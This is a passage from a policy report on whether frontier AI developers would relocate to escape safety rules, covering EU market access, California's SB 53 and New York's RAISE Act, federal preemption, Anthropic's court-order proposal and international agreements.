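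The resemblance may be a Brussels effect, or European and American lawmakers may both have copied the companies. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, and other developers promised similar measures in Seoul in 2024, more than a year before the Code. CSIS describes governments and companies as having shaped each other's ideas, which fits these dates better than European influence alone.

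### Keeping a product out of the market

Several technology companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe while they kept selling others there.

| Product | What the company did | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | Privacy |
| Meta's Threads, a social network | Launched in the EU in December 2023, five months after the US | Competition and data rules |
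| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU around the end of March 2025, five months after the US | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Excluded EU residents and companies from the licence, starting in September 2024 | Privacy |

In three of these four cases the company eventually launched. That suggests companies often use a delay to settle a legal question or press for a better answer, without meaning to give up the market. Google had to satisfy the Irish privacy regulator before launching Bard in Europe, and the regulator got it to add information and controls for users during the two-month delay.

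Both sides lost something. Apple could offer Europeans less reason to replace an old phone, and its customers paid for devices that lacked some of the advertised features. Meta's licence stopped European start-ups from building directly on its image models, which also made it easier for competitors to attract them. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of these losses.

These cases are imperfect evidence about safety rules, since the companies were worried about privacy and competition law. A short safety test is probably less threatening than a rule about what data a company may train on, because a company can pass the test without rebuilding its model. Withholding a frontier model would also be expensive. If Europe provided a hypothetical 15% of a developer's revenue, a year outside the market would cost it about 55 days of its total revenue, five times the maximum fine.

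A government may also lose access to a product for reasons unrelated to its own rules. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the American export controls of June 2026 cut Europeans off from two other models. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when the AI Office did not yet have its full powers. When a model is not on sale in Europe, the EU has to depend on such offers, as AISI does.

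Withholding an open-weight model from a country does little to protect that country. The sales rule would have stopped law-abiding Europeans from using Llama, but others could still download the weights from elsewhere in breach of the licence, and a foreign criminal could use them against a European hospital.

### What California and New York require

California and New York have tried another approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December.

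| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers whose frontier models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks |
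| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

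Neither New York's law nor California's depends on where a company has its headquarters, so moving to another state would not be enough to escape either. New York's covers models developed or used in the state, so it combines a location-based rule with a market-access rule. California's defines developers by their computing power and revenue.

No frontier developer appears to have left either state because of these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Companies' warnings about SB 1047 could still be right, because SB 53 requires much less, and mostly things that leading developers were already doing. Its maximum fine equals what Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the relocation condition, a company would be expected to stay put when a law costs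 it so little.

CSIS finds that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practice became law. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to drafts of SB 53 and RAISE, then removed it. Later state bills dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Illinois's recently approved SB 315 is an exception because it makes outside evaluation compulsory.

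California's law covers catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their own models, a risk the EU may have missed. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of this risk, even if a model never goes on sale. However, the summaries come from the developers, and the state has no testers of its own to check them.

### Federal attempts to override the states

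The states' laws face a greater threat from Washington than from companies moving away. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out ways to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state rules.

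An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to replace it. Neither appears to have done so with SB 53 or RAISE by early December 2026. The November elections made a simple ban on state AI laws less likely, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Congress may still replace the state rules with a federal law, but the new majority could make it stricter than the White House wants.

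A fair argument for national rules is that a developer would otherwise have to track different deadlines and definitions in each state. A single law would also remove any reason to move between states. But if Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing comparable in their place, developers would gain the freedom they might have sought by moving, without the expense.

### Anthropic's proposal for court orders

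In September 2026, Governor Newsom set up a group to recommend ways of strengthening California's law, SB 53. Anthropic replied on 15 October with a proposal that went much further than the existing law. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general. If there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the attorney general could ask a court to pause a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

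Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended directly on a company for money. OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but did not endorse court orders to block models.

Anthropic's proposal would reach the decisions that pre-release tests and sales rules influence least. It would also be fairer to developers than the export controls of June 2026, because a judge would hear both sides and apply a legal standard. But evidence would be hard to obtain in time. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its release, which would leave an attorney general very little time to prepare a case. Evaluators already working inside the company could report a danger earlier.

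Whether a power to stop dangerous models is more likely to drive companies away than a duty to have every model tested depends on how often a court would use it. In the invented example of the developer based in Britain, a 60-day worldwide delay to all ten releases cost $6 billion, and moving cost $3 billion. If a court imposed such a delay on only one release in twenty, the developer's expected cost would be $300 million, a tenth of the cost of moving. A government can therefore hold a very strong power without giving careful companies much reason to leave, as long as it uses the power rarely and predictably.

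Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would give the US Commerce Department a similar role. A company could not avoid a federal power, as it might a Californian one, by moving its laboratory to Nevada.

### What a middle-sized country could do

Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have smaller markets than the EU and no authority over the headquarters of the leading American developers. They could still make access for their testers a legal condition of selling a frontier model there. In Britain, such a law could require developers to give AISI the model two weeks before its British launch, limit testing to those two weeks and leave the release decision with the company unless Parliament chose otherwise. It could copy the EU's rules on access and logging so that developers would not have to prepare for two systems.

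Whether a company would accept this depends on what the duty costs and how much the market is worth. The table uses invented figures. It assumes each test costs $5 million, the developer releases two models a year, and countries acting together accept one shared test.

| Duty | Yearly cost to the developer | Small market worth $8m a year in profit | Market like Britain's, worth $400m | Five such markets together, worth $2bn |
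|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test before each release | $10m | Withholds its models | Stays | Stays |
| A costly safeguard that it must apply worldwide | $1bn | Withholds its models | Withholds its models | Stays |

Britain could probably require a short test on its own, but it would need partners to impose a duty that changed a model for everyone. If five small countries each insisted on a separate test, a developer might withdraw its product from all of them. If they agreed on a single $10 million test, passing it would give the developer access to $40 million in profit.

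The law would not prevent the US government from again asking companies to withhold models from AISI. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch, which would hurt British customers. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the test begin on the day of release if a foreign government had forbidden earlier access. AISI could then no longer influence the launch, but it would still receive versions of the model with the safeguards off, which the public never sees, unless the foreign government objected to that too.

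Procurement is a faster option, because ministers can set conditions for what the government buys without a new AI law. They could refuse to use any model in hospitals or tax offices until AISI had tested it, whether the supplier was British or foreign. This would have less influence on a developer with little interest in public contracts. A company could also satisfy a badly written condition by submitting an old model for government use while keeping its newest one from AISI. Ministers could prevent that by making the condition cover all the supplier's frontier models.

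The third option is joint action, which could begin with countries agreeing to accept each other's tests. It could combine Britain's larger team of testers with the EU's stronger legal powers. Canada has proposed a more formal body, a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter asked the EU to support it. Such a board would help most if its members promised to act on its findings in their own markets.

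### Network, principles and compact

Governments already cooperate internationally on AI safety in several ways, but an agreement affects relocation only if it changes what a company would face after moving.

| Arrangement | Does it bind anyone? | Does it reduce the gain from moving? |
|---|---|---|
| International network of institutes | No | Only indirectly, by making common tests easier |
| Dumfries House Principles | Unclear, with no known penalty | Very little |
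| Proposed Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Possibly, if its members turn it into law |
| EU AI Act, for comparison | Yes, for developers that sell in the EU | Yes, while they keep European customers |

The network began work in 2024 and soon ran joint tests. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led a first trial on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a later exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. These exercises helped the institutes find out why two teams could get different results from the same model. But anyone could download all three models, so the exercises did not show that the network could obtain a closed model from a reluctant company. The network's guidance on good evaluation could become the basis of a shared legal test, but only governments can make that test compulsory.

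The Dumfries House Principles bind companies more visibly because the companies themselves signed them. The signatories promised to make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. In theory, this promise still applies if a company relocates. But LaCasse reports that it was unclear whether the principles were binding, and testers have no score to check for a phrase like "honest by design". A company that broke its promise might be embarrassed, whether it was based in London or Dubai.

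The Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to secure during Britain's G20 presidency, has more potential because governments would sign it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so nearly all frontier developers are based within it. If every member required independent checks, a company would gain little by moving from one to another. Even a credible plan to require them would make moving less attractive.

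There are good reasons to expect a weaker agreement. The Trump administration has opposed foreign regulation of American technology, and G20 declarations do not usually create legal duties. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that EU leaders hoped the American elections would make a global agreement easier, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected talks with Congress to take time. Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are outside the G20, so a developer could still relocate to a country the compact does not cover.

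Signatories could apply the compact to every model sold in their markets, wherever its developer was based. Without such a clause, a developer could escape the compact by moving to a country that hadn't signed it.
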